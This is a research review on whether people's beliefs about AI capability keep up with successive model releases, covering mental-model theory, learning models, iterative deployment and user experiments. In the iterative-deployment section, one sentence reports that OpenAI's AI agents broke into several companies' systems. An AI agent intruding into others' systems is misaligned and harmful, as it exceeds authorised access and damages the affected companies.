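# Do users' mental models of AI systems keep pace with successive model releases?

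## What a mental model of an AI system is, and what keeping pace would require

Psychologists and interface designers use the term *mental model* for a person's working beliefs about what a system does, how it does it, and when it will succeed or fail. For example, someone who lets a chatbot draft letters but never lets it add up a column of figures is acting on a mental model of the chatbot. Developers keep replacing the system behind the same chat window, so beliefs that were right about last year's version may be wrong about this year's. Testing whether users' beliefs keep pace with these replacements first requires a definition of "keeping pace".

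### Origins of the idea

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that a person can anticipate the results of an action. His favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that looks nothing like the earth, moon or sea but still predicts the tides (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024, *Reasoning about possibilities*). More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird began a separate theory, in which people understand a description by building a model with the same structure as the situation, and accept a conclusion if it holds in every model they have built.

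Such models can make people confidently wrong. In one problem, people are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They are then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, and asked whether she is looking at the TV. Most people answer yes, but it could be that only the statement about Mark is true, and Jane is kneeling but looking elsewhere. Johnson-Laird and Ragni trace the error to quick, intuitive models, which represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false.

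Johnson-Laird's models are short-lived aids to reasoning. The sense that matters for AI systems is closer to Donald Norman's in his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which discusses how people understand calculators, text editors and other devices. Norman distinguished the target system, *t*, from an accurate and complete account of it, *C(t)*, which a designer or teacher works out. The user has only a mental model, *M(t)*, built up through use. It has to work well enough, but it need not be accurate and usually isn't. Norman found that such models were incomplete and unstable, and that people mixed up similar devices. Experienced calculator users pressed the clear key several times on machines that did not need it, because one cautious rule for every calculator was easier to keep than a separate rule for each.

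The designer of ordinary software has *C(t)* and can try to convey it to users. Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (2025), points out that this isn't true of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers often keep the training details private, and even open models are too complex for anyone to interpret fully. Since no one can give users a complete account, they have to rely on experience, all of which comes from particular versions.

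Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Academies report on what software users know, reserves it for knowledge of how a system works that is detailed enough for the user to try out actions mentally before choosing one. This definition excludes a memorised string of commands, and it would also exclude a prompt that someone keeps because it once worked. The broader sense is more useful here because a person can know nothing about how a language model works and still have firm expectations about what it will get right.

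### Capability, error, trust and reliance

A *capability belief* is the part of a mental model that concerns how well the system will do on a given task. For example, a student might expect a chatbot to translate a paragraph of French correctly nine times out of ten.

The *error boundary* is the line between the tasks a system gets right and those it gets wrong. If a chatbot adds short columns of figures correctly and long ones incorrectly, its boundary lies at some length in between. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the boundary as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the system's answer *h(x)*, and returns "true" when the answer is correct and "false" when it is not. In its simplest form, the user's model of the boundary is another function, *m(x′)*, which marks the inputs on which the user trusts the system. Here *x′* stands for the features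 of the input that the user can see, which may differ from the features the system responds to. Two requests can therefore look alike to the user even though the system answers one correctly and the other incorrectly.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A traveller who feels at ease letting a chatbot plan the connections for an expensive journey trusts it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The same traveller relies on the chatbot by booking the trains it lists without checking a timetable. People over-rely when they accept wrong outputs and under-rely when they reject right ones. Beliefs influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances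 allow, so people's trust may not match their beliefs, and their reliance may not match their trust.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's expectation of how often the system will be right matches how often it is right. A lawyer who expects a chatbot to write seven good case summaries out of ten, and gets seven, is well calibrated, even if the lawyer can't predict which three will be bad.

### Three tests of keeping pace

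The lawyer's case is why this report splits "keeping pace" into three tests. Users pass the noticing test if they detect that the system has changed. They pass the level test if their estimate of its overall accuracy matches the new version. They pass the boundary test if they know which tasks the new version fails, including any that it has begun to fail. A user's *lag* is the difference between a belief that still reflects an earlier version and the system's present capability.

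Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others. Someone who reads a release announcement has noticed the change but may not know how large it is. Someone who starts using the chatbot after the release has no change to notice but might still learn the chatbot's level and boundary well.

A hypothetical case shows how far level and boundary can diverge. Suppose a user brings a chatbot 100 tasks a month, 50 sums and 50 questions about what a source document says. The developer then replaces the chatbot with a new version.

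| Task | Old version: right answers | New version: right answers | What the user expects of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sums | 20 | 48 | 30 |
| 50 source questions | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| All 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

The user's overall estimate is exactly right, but she assumes that the update added ten right answers on each kind of task. It actually added 28 on the sums and lost 8 on the source questions. So she accepts every answer about sources, 18 of which are wrong, and redoes all 50 sums by hand, 48 of which were already right. If she had known the boundary, she would have accepted the sums and checked the answers about sources, letting through 2 errors instead of 18 with the same 50 checks.

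The update in the table also has imperfect *backward compatibility*, which Bansal and colleagues measure as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. Of the 60 questions the old version got right, the new one gets at most 52 right, because the answers to at least 8 source questions went from right to wrong. These errors are the dangerous ones because she had learned to trust the chatbot on source questions.

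Lee and See drew similar distinctions two decades ago for autopilots and factory controllers. Trust has high *functional specificity* when a person judges each function of a machine separately, and low specificity when one judgement covers the whole machine. The user in the table needs one more separate judgement. *Temporal specificity* is sensitivity to changes in capability over time, which is close to the noticing test. Trust has poor *resolution* if it changes only a little when capability changes a lot. A user with poor resolution could notice every release and still fall further behind on level each time.

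For some systems, nobody could completely pass the boundary test. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, a theoretical synthesis, describes language models as having "jagged intelligence", with superhuman results on some tasks, brittle failures on others, and an uneven, moving boundary between them. A chatbot may also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Bansal and colleagues tested a mild form of this inconsistency on paid participants, who had to decide when to accept a simulated assistant's advice. The share who chose correctly rose over time when errors fell only on one side of a describable line, but stayed close to half when errors could occur on both sides, even if less often on one. Passing the boundary test therefore has to mean knowing where errors are more and less likely. A study in which people must find a sharp line will fail them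 for reasons unrelated to whether their mental models lag behind new releases.

### What a release changes for the user

The plainest case is a new model under an old interface, which Hoefer describes as a system with "entirely different 'brains' but the same old 'skin.'" Users may see nothing on the screen that prompts them to think again, and if the developer does not announce the change, it is a *silent update*. Hoefer cites research by the usability specialist K. Moran on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose users learned early on how little the assistants could do and did not test their limits after they had improved. Hoefer presumes that these users had dismissed the assistants, which would be a clear example of mental models lagging behind the system.

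A developer can also leave the old model available and change the *default*, the model that answers unless the user picks another. Two people using the same app can then get different models if one of them has changed the setting. With *routing*, software behind the chat window sends some requests to a stronger model and others to a cheaper one. If the user cannot see which model answered, two fairly predictable systems will look like a single erratic one, much like the two-sided errors that participants in the experiment could not work out. The *access tier*, the free or paid level of a service, also affects which model a user gets. A free user may get a new model later than a paying colleague, or not at all, so the two may describe "the chatbot" differently and both be accurate.

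Whether a user's view of AI is wrong depends on which model they use. Someone's low opinion of AI in general may be accurate for the free model they use. Studies that score users against the best model on the market will count such people as lagging, so the fair comparison is with the version each user has used.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many academic disciplines, show how fast the best models are improving. In the January 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 the developer Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, meaning software outside the model itself, while the models of early 2025 answered without them, so the gap reflects both better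 models and access to tools. Even so, someone whose beliefs about capability date from January 2025 has a great deal to revise. Knowing the two scores would help that person revise their beliefs about the level of performance on this exam, but not about the boundary, because a single score does not identify the questions a model still gets wrong.

Some developers argue for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing increasingly capable systems in steps so that society can adjust between releases. They are counting on people to revise their mental models as new systems come out.

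### How researchers measure these beliefs

The most direct measure is predicted accuracy. A researcher shows participants a task, asks how likely the AI is to get it right, and compares their predictions with the AI's actual answers. If the tasks come from both sides of the error boundary, this method can separately score participants' beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy level and about where that boundary lies. But the researcher picks the tasks, which may be unlike anything participants would ask, and the question can produce a belief they didn't hold before. People also don't always act on the predictions they give.

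Reliance choices are a measure closer to action. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and having the answer computed independently paid nothing. For a participant who thinks Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting is worth 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.8. If participants only want to maximise earnings, each choice therefore shows only whether they put *p* above or below 0.8, and those who put it at 0.81 and at 0.99 behave identically. Reliance also depends on things other than belief. Lee and See list workload and people's confidence in their own ability, and note that an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on.

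Interviews, along with methods such as asking people to think aloud or draw the system, reveal beliefs that questions about accuracy would miss. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal, gives the example of a programmer who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read files on a project's "ignore" list, and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company. Hoefer had 18 people talk through their use of an AI calendar that takes spoken instructions. One felt they had to report the day as a strict list of events, though the system could generally handle a rambling story. Another assumed they had to "speak like a computer" after experience with Zoom's transcripts. The computer science students were the most cautious. Interviews rarely yield a number that can be compared with the system's accuracy. The researcher also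 ends up with a model of the user's model, which Norman wrote as *C(M(t))* and which may be tidier than the original.

Logs of real use cover long periods, including releases, without anyone having to question users. In one log from the Marvin experiments, the AI erred on every small circle. The participant first learned to override it on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and made most of the wrong decisions in the first 45 or so rounds before settling on the right rule. The task had three visible features, feedback after every round and an AI that never changed. Chat logs are harder to interpret because they contain only the requests that people chose to make. A person who gave up on a chatbot's arithmetic a year ago leaves no sums in the log, and neither does a person who never needed any. People can also keep up a habit after they stop believing it is necessary.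 Norman's calculator users knew that the extra key presses were unnecessary but went on making them, and a log would have recorded only the presses.

Researchers have not settled on any one of these measures. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) systematically reviewed 88 empirical studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others examined lay theories about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Findings about drivers and chatbot users may therefore differ only because the studies used different methods.

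Holstein and Satzger (2025) observe in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that research on joint decisions by people and AI has generally treated the human as "fixed" and largely neglected how mental models evolve with continued use. A study that measures users' beliefs once can establish how accurate they were at that time, but researchers have to measure them again after the system has changed to find out whether they are catching up or falling behind.

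## Theory: when gradual releases should produce accurate beliefs and when they should not

OpenAI has repeatedly argued for iterative deployment since 2023, partly because it claims that people will understand AI better if they encounter it in small steps than all at once. Simple models of learning show what conditions this claim requires and how inaccurate beliefs become when one of them fails.

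### OpenAI's argument and its assumptions

The original argument for gradual releases is in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It expected such systems to speed up change and thought it better for society to adjust gradually. It argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand what was happening and to "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" while the stakes were fairly low.

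OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) traces the policy to a change of view. The company once thought AGI would arrive in a single jump, which is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This argument depends on how much people can learn from one version about the next.

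In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the strategy in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time, though the company has other safety strategies too. Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international body able to slow frontier development when needed so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". They evidently accept that releases could come too fast. In November, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, Altman called the incidents lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *New York Times*.

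Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes OpenAI's two principles. The second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to no limits at all. Neither principle requires developers to delay the next release until people understand the current one.

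Much of the argument for gradual releases could hold even if ordinary users learned nothing, because developers can study misuse and lawmakers can act on expert advice. The part about users depends on four assumptions: that people keep using the systems, use the current version, find out whether its answers were right, and revise their beliefs enough.

### Learning after a single upgrade

Suppose all four assumptions hold. A standard model of how a careful person would then learn is the Beta-Bernoulli rule, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use as a benchmark for people's beliefs about AI accuracy:

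belief = (*S*·*p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p*₀ is the old belief, *S* is the weight of past experience measured in tasks, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures seen since. A user with *p*₀ = 0.60 and *S* = 50 updates as if they remembered 30 successes and 20 failures. The new belief is the share of successes among all remembered and new tasks.

Now suppose the developer replaces the chatbot with one that is right 90% of the time. The table shows what this user and a second user, whose past experience counts for only 5 tasks, would come to believe if the new chatbot succeeded on exactly 90% of their tasks.

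| Tasks done with the new version | Belief if *S* = 50 | Belief if *S* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The experienced user needs 250 tasks to get within 5 points of the truth and 1,450 to get within 1 point. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, where accepting advice paid off only if it was more than 80% likely to be right, this user would reject good advice for the first 100 rounds. Real people may need about twice as many tasks in each case, because participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment by the same three researchers, updated their beliefs at about half the rate the rule prescribes.

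Learning is slow because the rule treats accuracy as fixed, and if accuracy were fixed, it would make sense to count the old version's failures against the new one. Users have reason to cut *S*, in effect moving from the middle column to the right-hand one, only if they know that a release has replaced the model. Silent updates should therefore slow learning most for the people with the longest experience, while a newcomer with no strong expectations starts with a small *S* and catches up in a few dozen tasks.

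To learn the error boundary, the user also has to apply the rule separately to each kind of task. Someone who spreads 250 tasks evenly over ten kinds of work gets only 25 pieces of feedback on each. With *S* = 50 for each kind, that feedback moves the user's belief from 0.60 to 0.70 where the new accuracy is 0.90. Pooling the feedback would be faster but would teach the user only the model's overall accuracy.

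### Learning under steady improvement

Users can form accurate beliefs more easily when a long period without changes follows a single upgrade. If the chatbot keeps improving, a user who weighs all experience equally falls further behind. For example, if a user starts with no past experience and the chatbot improves steadily from 60% to 90% over 300 tasks, the user's final belief is the average over the whole period, about 75%. That is 15 points below the chatbot's current level.

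A user who lets old evidence fade does much better. In a rule that Biswas and colleagues call prediction-error learning, the user moves a fixed fraction *a* of the way from the current belief towards each new outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose accuracy rises by *d* before every task, and that the user's average lag after the last task was *L*. By the time the next answer arrives the gap is *L* + *d*. The update closes a fraction *a* of it and leaves (1 − *a*)(*L* + *d*). The lag stops changing when this equals *L*, which happens at

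*L* = (1 − *a*)*d* / *a*

With *a* = 0.05, the lag settles at 1.9 percentage points even when improvement is as fast as 10 percentage points every 100 tasks (*d* = 0.001).

A higher *a* would shrink the lag further, but a user who reacts strongly to each outcome is also at the mercy of luck. With accuracy near 80%, the typical random error in the belief (its standard deviation) grows as the lag falls:

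| Learning rate *a* | Lag when *d* = 0.001 | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.20 | 0.4 points | 13.3 points |

So even the users in the middle row, whose average belief is nearly right, are individually off by about 6 points at any given time. Averaging their survey answers would make them look well informed, though many would be poorly calibrated.

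Some errors in users' beliefs come from bias rather than lag. Biswas and colleagues also consider learners who react more strongly to bad news than to good. Someone who gives each failure twice the weight of a success will settle on an estimate of about 82% for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Unlike a lag, this error doesn't shrink with practice on an unchanged version.

### People who stop trying, and people who stop checking

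All of these users keep getting feedback, but many people don't, and whether they do depends partly on what they already believe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named one consequence the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or novel ones. This happens because they try overrated options again and discover the mistake, but avoid underrated ones and so don't correct their beliefs about them.

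In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) shows that people can underestimate something if they use it less after bad results, even if they don't avoid it completely. In his example, the true average payoff is zero. A learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, the ten extra observations bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If it is −1, the single extra observation brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad luck are equally likely at the start, but later observations are less likely to correct for bad luck, so about 59% of learners end up with an average below the truth.

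Better reasoning only partly removes the problem. Denrell proves that the beliefs of ideal Bayesian learners, who correctly allow for sample size, are right on average across many learners. But when the quantities involved are normally distributed, most of these learners still have beliefs that are too low, balanced by a minority whose beliefs are too high.

In Denrell's model, the option itself never changes, and the bias fades as samples accumulate. If a chatbot keeps improving, however, the error grows for anyone who has stopped using it. Suppose someone quits when the chatbot is right 60% of the time and correctly believes that figure. If each release adds 5 percentage points, their belief is off by 5 points after one release and 30 points after six. Their own experience can't correct the error because they no longer use the chatbot. The user with *a* = 0.05, who kept using it, would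 be 1.9 points behind even under the much faster improvement assumed above.

*Bimodal AI Beliefs*, a forum post, describes much the same process without the mathematics. A typical layperson hears large claims about ChatGPT, tests it with increasingly tricky questions, catches an error, decides it is a "toy" and stops testing it. People who use a chatbot for work learn how to phrase their questions and forgive the occasional mistake because they find it so useful. Opinions should therefore split into two groups that drift apart as the models improve, until capabilities become too obvious to deny. The post offers no data for this. It also says that badly phrased questions get worse answers, so a low opinion may be accurate for the person asking. The same may be true for someone using a free model.

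The hot stove argument depends on users finding out how well the system did. With a chatbot they often don't, because a wrong summary can look just like a right one until someone checks it against the source. If people check less as their trust grows, those who think highly of the system get little feedback. Denrell proves that when a learner samples less after good results, the bias reverses and the final average is too high in expectation.

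The hypothetical user in the previous section redid all 50 sums by hand and accepted every answer about sources. Within a month, checking the sums would show her that the chatbot now gets nearly all of them right. She would not learn that its answers about sources had got worse, because she never checks them. Doubt preserves underestimates if it leads people to quit, and corrects them if it leads people to check. But this checking leaves overestimates in place, because people don't check the answers they trust. Whether users of a changing system mostly under-rely or over-rely therefore depends on whether doubt more often leads them to quit or to check, which is an empirical question.

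### Why small steps are hard to notice

A release could bring lapsed users back, or prompt active ones to discount their old experience, if they noticed that it had changed something. Small steps make this hard. Imagine a user who keeps a tally of right and wrong answers for each version and compares the two with a standard statistical test. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the versions are equally accurate (a 5% two-sided test), and detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed with each version is roughly

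*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the two chosen error rates. Telling 60% from 90% takes about 29 tasks per version. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900, and telling 80% from 82% takes about 6,000. At 100 tasks a month, 6,000 tasks is five years with each version, and few models stay on the market that long. Because the difference is squared, halving the size of a step roughly quadruples the evidence needed to see it.

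A change in overall accuracy is the hardest to notice, though, and users can detect a change concentrated in one kind of task sooner. In the hypothetical table, the chatbot's accuracy on sums rose from 40% to 96%, which users could detect by trying about a dozen sums with each version. They would have to check about 120 answers per version to detect the fall on source questions from 80% to 64%. Users can also put the same question to both versions when both are available, or notice a new writing style unrelated to accuracy. The formula only indicates how little users could learn from their own tallies, and experiments are needed to measure how often real people detect a change of model.

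Users can learn from gradual changes without noticing them. The user with *a* = 0.05 never runs a test or detects a release, yet stays within 2 points on average. Gradual change makes beliefs less accurate among people who reconsider them only when something prompts them to.

### What small steps are still good for

Releasing improvements in smaller steps reduces a user's largest error but not their average error. Suppose one developer releases a 10-point upgrade every 100 tasks and another releases a 1-point upgrade every 10 tasks. With the large upgrades, a user with *a* = 0.05 is about 10 points behind just after each release and about 1 point behind 45 tasks later. With the small upgrades, the same user's lag moves between about 1.5 and 2.5 points. The average lag is exactly 1.9 points in both cases, measured after the user updates their belief on each task. This average depends on the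 speed of improvement and on *a*, not on how the developer divides the improvement into releases.

Small steps, which replace a few large errors with many small ones, are worth having if a 10-point error does more than ten times the harm of a 1-point error. This is plausible where a large enough error can change what someone does, such as leading them to send an answer to a client instead of checking it. A small step also limits how much can go wrong before anyone reacts, which is closer to what OpenAI meant by avoiding situations with only one chance to get things right. But splitting one upgrade into ten would not reduce the average lag. To do that, the developer has to slow the improvement itself, which *Built for broad benefit* allows for, or help users learn faster.

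Small releases seem worse than large ones at keeping beliefs accurate among people who have stopped using the system. These people miss the same total improvement either way, but a large release is more likely to make them try the system again. A developer who wanted both current and former users to have accurate beliefs would have to change capabilities in small steps, make announcements big enough to notice, and announce losses as well as gains.

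### What other people's reports add

News and word of mouth can in principle replace much personal experience. Suppose the user with *S* = 50 and *p*₀ = 0.60 reads that the new version answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. If she treats those as 1,000 tasks of her own, her belief rises to 0.89. If she suspects that the test is unlike her work and counts the report as 10 tasks, it rises only to 0.65. The second reaction may be more sensible, since she can't learn the error boundary from one score, and the score may belong to a paid model she can't use.

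Reports are also biased. Denrell notes that negative reviews outlast positive ones when consumers avoid products with poor reviews and review only what they buy. Similarly, an old complaint about a chatbot can keep circulating after a new version has fixed the fault. Marketing pushes beliefs in the opposite direction, but it can backfire. In *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, large claims prompt newcomers to test the chatbot harder and make its first error more disappointing.

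Access to a new model can matter more than information about it. The same post describes the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a rare occasion when the gap between the two groups narrowed. Most people use only free models, and for many of them R1 was the first that worked through a chain of reasoning before answering. A news story may persuade people that something has changed, but they have to use the new version and check its output to learn where it fails.

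### Predictions that observations could test

The models above make claims specific enough to be wrong:

- Among active users who get feedback, lag should shrink with the number of tasks done on the new version. If heavy users are still as far behind as light users after hundreds of checked tasks, the problem is bias or a failure to revise, and gradual releases won't cure it.
- After a silent update, people with long experience of the old version should need more tasks to catch up than newcomers do. Equal speed would suggest that old experience carries little weight.
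- People who have stopped using AI should underestimate it by more after each release, so that beliefs in the population spread apart. If their estimates rise as fast as those of active users, news and word of mouth are doing the work.
- Active users' estimates should drift upwards across a run of small upgrades even when hardly anyone can say that a particular upgrade happened. Estimates that move only after publicised releases would count against this.
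- Users should learn a new version's overall level before they learn its error boundary, and they should be slowest to discover failures on tasks where they had stopped checking. Finding that people spot new failures as quickly as new successes would count against the argument about checking.

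## Experiments on what people infer from an AI's successes and failures

The learners in the previous section either judged each kind of task separately or averaged over all tasks. Real users do something in between. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a physics problem will probably trust it more with algebra, but perhaps no more with Japanese literature. Several research groups have studied such inferences without changing the AI. Their results matter for new releases because users who have tried a new version on a few tasks must guess how well it does on the rest.

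### Generalising from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the *human generalization function*, *b(x | x′, f)*, as a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered another question, *x′*.

The researchers recruited participants through the online platform Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether the model had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers never named a model, so the answers reflect beliefs about language models in general.

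For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change beliefs, and showed participants more of those. BERT separated these pairs from the rest fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalise in consistent ways that depend on what the questions are about.

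BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs more often than a right one, with an average probability of 46% for wrong answers and 32% for right ones. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise people's confidence that the model can answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowers it.

In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues compared predictions about language models with predictions about other people. Participants' confidence matched other people's accuracy better than it matched the models' accuracy. One would expect this if people judge AI by rules they learned from judging each other.

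### Why a stronger model can score worse

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions. Users instead choose what to ask, and they choose according to their beliefs. A model's accuracy in use is therefore

Σ *h(x | f)* · *t(x, f(x))*

where *h(x | f)* is the share of a person's requests that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A better model can raise *t* but also change *h*.

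Vafa and colleagues give an example in which model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly judges that A can do only arithmetic but assumes that B can do all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user asks A only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers out of 100, but asks B all the questions and gets 200 right out of 300. B can do everything A can and more, but a third of its answers to this user are wrong.

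To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored each one as follows:

1. They drew two questions at random and marked the model's answers to both.
2. They used BERT to estimate how strongly a person who had seen the first result would believe that the second answer was right. Call this belief *b*.
3. They gave the model *b* points if the second answer was right and *α*(1 − *b*) points if it was wrong.
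4. They added up the points over 500 pairs and divided by the maximum available, which is 1 for each right answer and *α* for each wrong one.

The number *α* measures how bad a mistake is. With *α* = 1, using the model is worthwhile whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *α* = 99, it has to be more than 99% likely. A hypothetical case shows why the ranking of two models can reverse. It assumes, for simplicity, that people hold the same belief about every answer from a given model.

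| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| People's belief that an answer is right | 60% | 70% |
| Score when 50% certainty is enough | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Score when 99% certainty is needed | 0.40 | 0.32 |

People trust the stronger model more because they have seen it succeed more often. That trust mostly helps when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes do serious harm, wrong answers get almost all the weight, and people's doubt about those answers was only 30% for the stronger model, compared with 40% for the weaker one.

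Vafa and colleagues tested eight models available by early 2024. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates, not those of people who had used GPT-4. The last scoring step also gives a model no credit for making fewer mistakes. In the hypothetical table, the stronger model gets two questions wrong that people think it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and the weaker model gets five wrong at 60%, so the weaker one would mislead people more in total. The real scores suggest that GPT-4's remaining errors were no easier to foresee than those of a far weaker model, but they don't show that people would have been better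 off with Alpaca.

### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these misjudgments because they assess an AI as they would assess a student. In this account, people assume that each problem has a certain difficulty and that each solver has a single level of ability that affects success on every problem.

Suppose strong students solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 90% and 10%. Weak students are then ten times as likely as strong ones to fail an easy problem (10% against 1%), but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 40%). Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence of low ability. Likewise, solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, while solving an easy one is almost no evidence.

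This reasoning works for students, but it can go wrong for an AI that finds different things hard. *Projection of human difficulty* means expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard, and easy what people find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux represent it as

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty

where *λ* is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who projects completely.

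They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023) answered 82% correctly. It failed about as often on the easiest problems as on the hardest, so human difficulty did not help predict its mistakes.

In an experiment in December 2023, 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. The average estimate, 80%, almost exactly matched ChatGPT's actual success rate. Participants had learned or guessed how well it did overall, but they misjudged which problems it would get wrong.

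The researchers then revealed one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem. Consistent with the student analogy, participants raised their estimates more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. According to the researchers' regressions, a success on one of the hardest problems raised participants' estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference between easy and hard problems was about 5 points.

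GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not present its results as a guide to the best models. They also declined to call projection a bias. Someone who knows little about how an AI works has few better starting points, and learning about every task separately would take much longer. Projection does no harm when an AI fails on the tasks that people find hard. It therefore misleads users of a new release more the more that release's failures differ from human ones.

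In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested for projection by measuring how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The researchers had planted errors in one, three or five of the attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

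The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had only wanted to maximise their earnings, and had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The average bid fell by 6 cents between one error and five, compared with 20 cents under those assumptions. One possible reason is that participants, who had to write their own prompts, doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

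Bids did not differ significantly by the kind of diagram on which the tool failed, averaging 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. This isn't strong evidence against projection, because the 5-point difference that Dreyfuss and Raux found after failures would be worth only 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward, and Anthis and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

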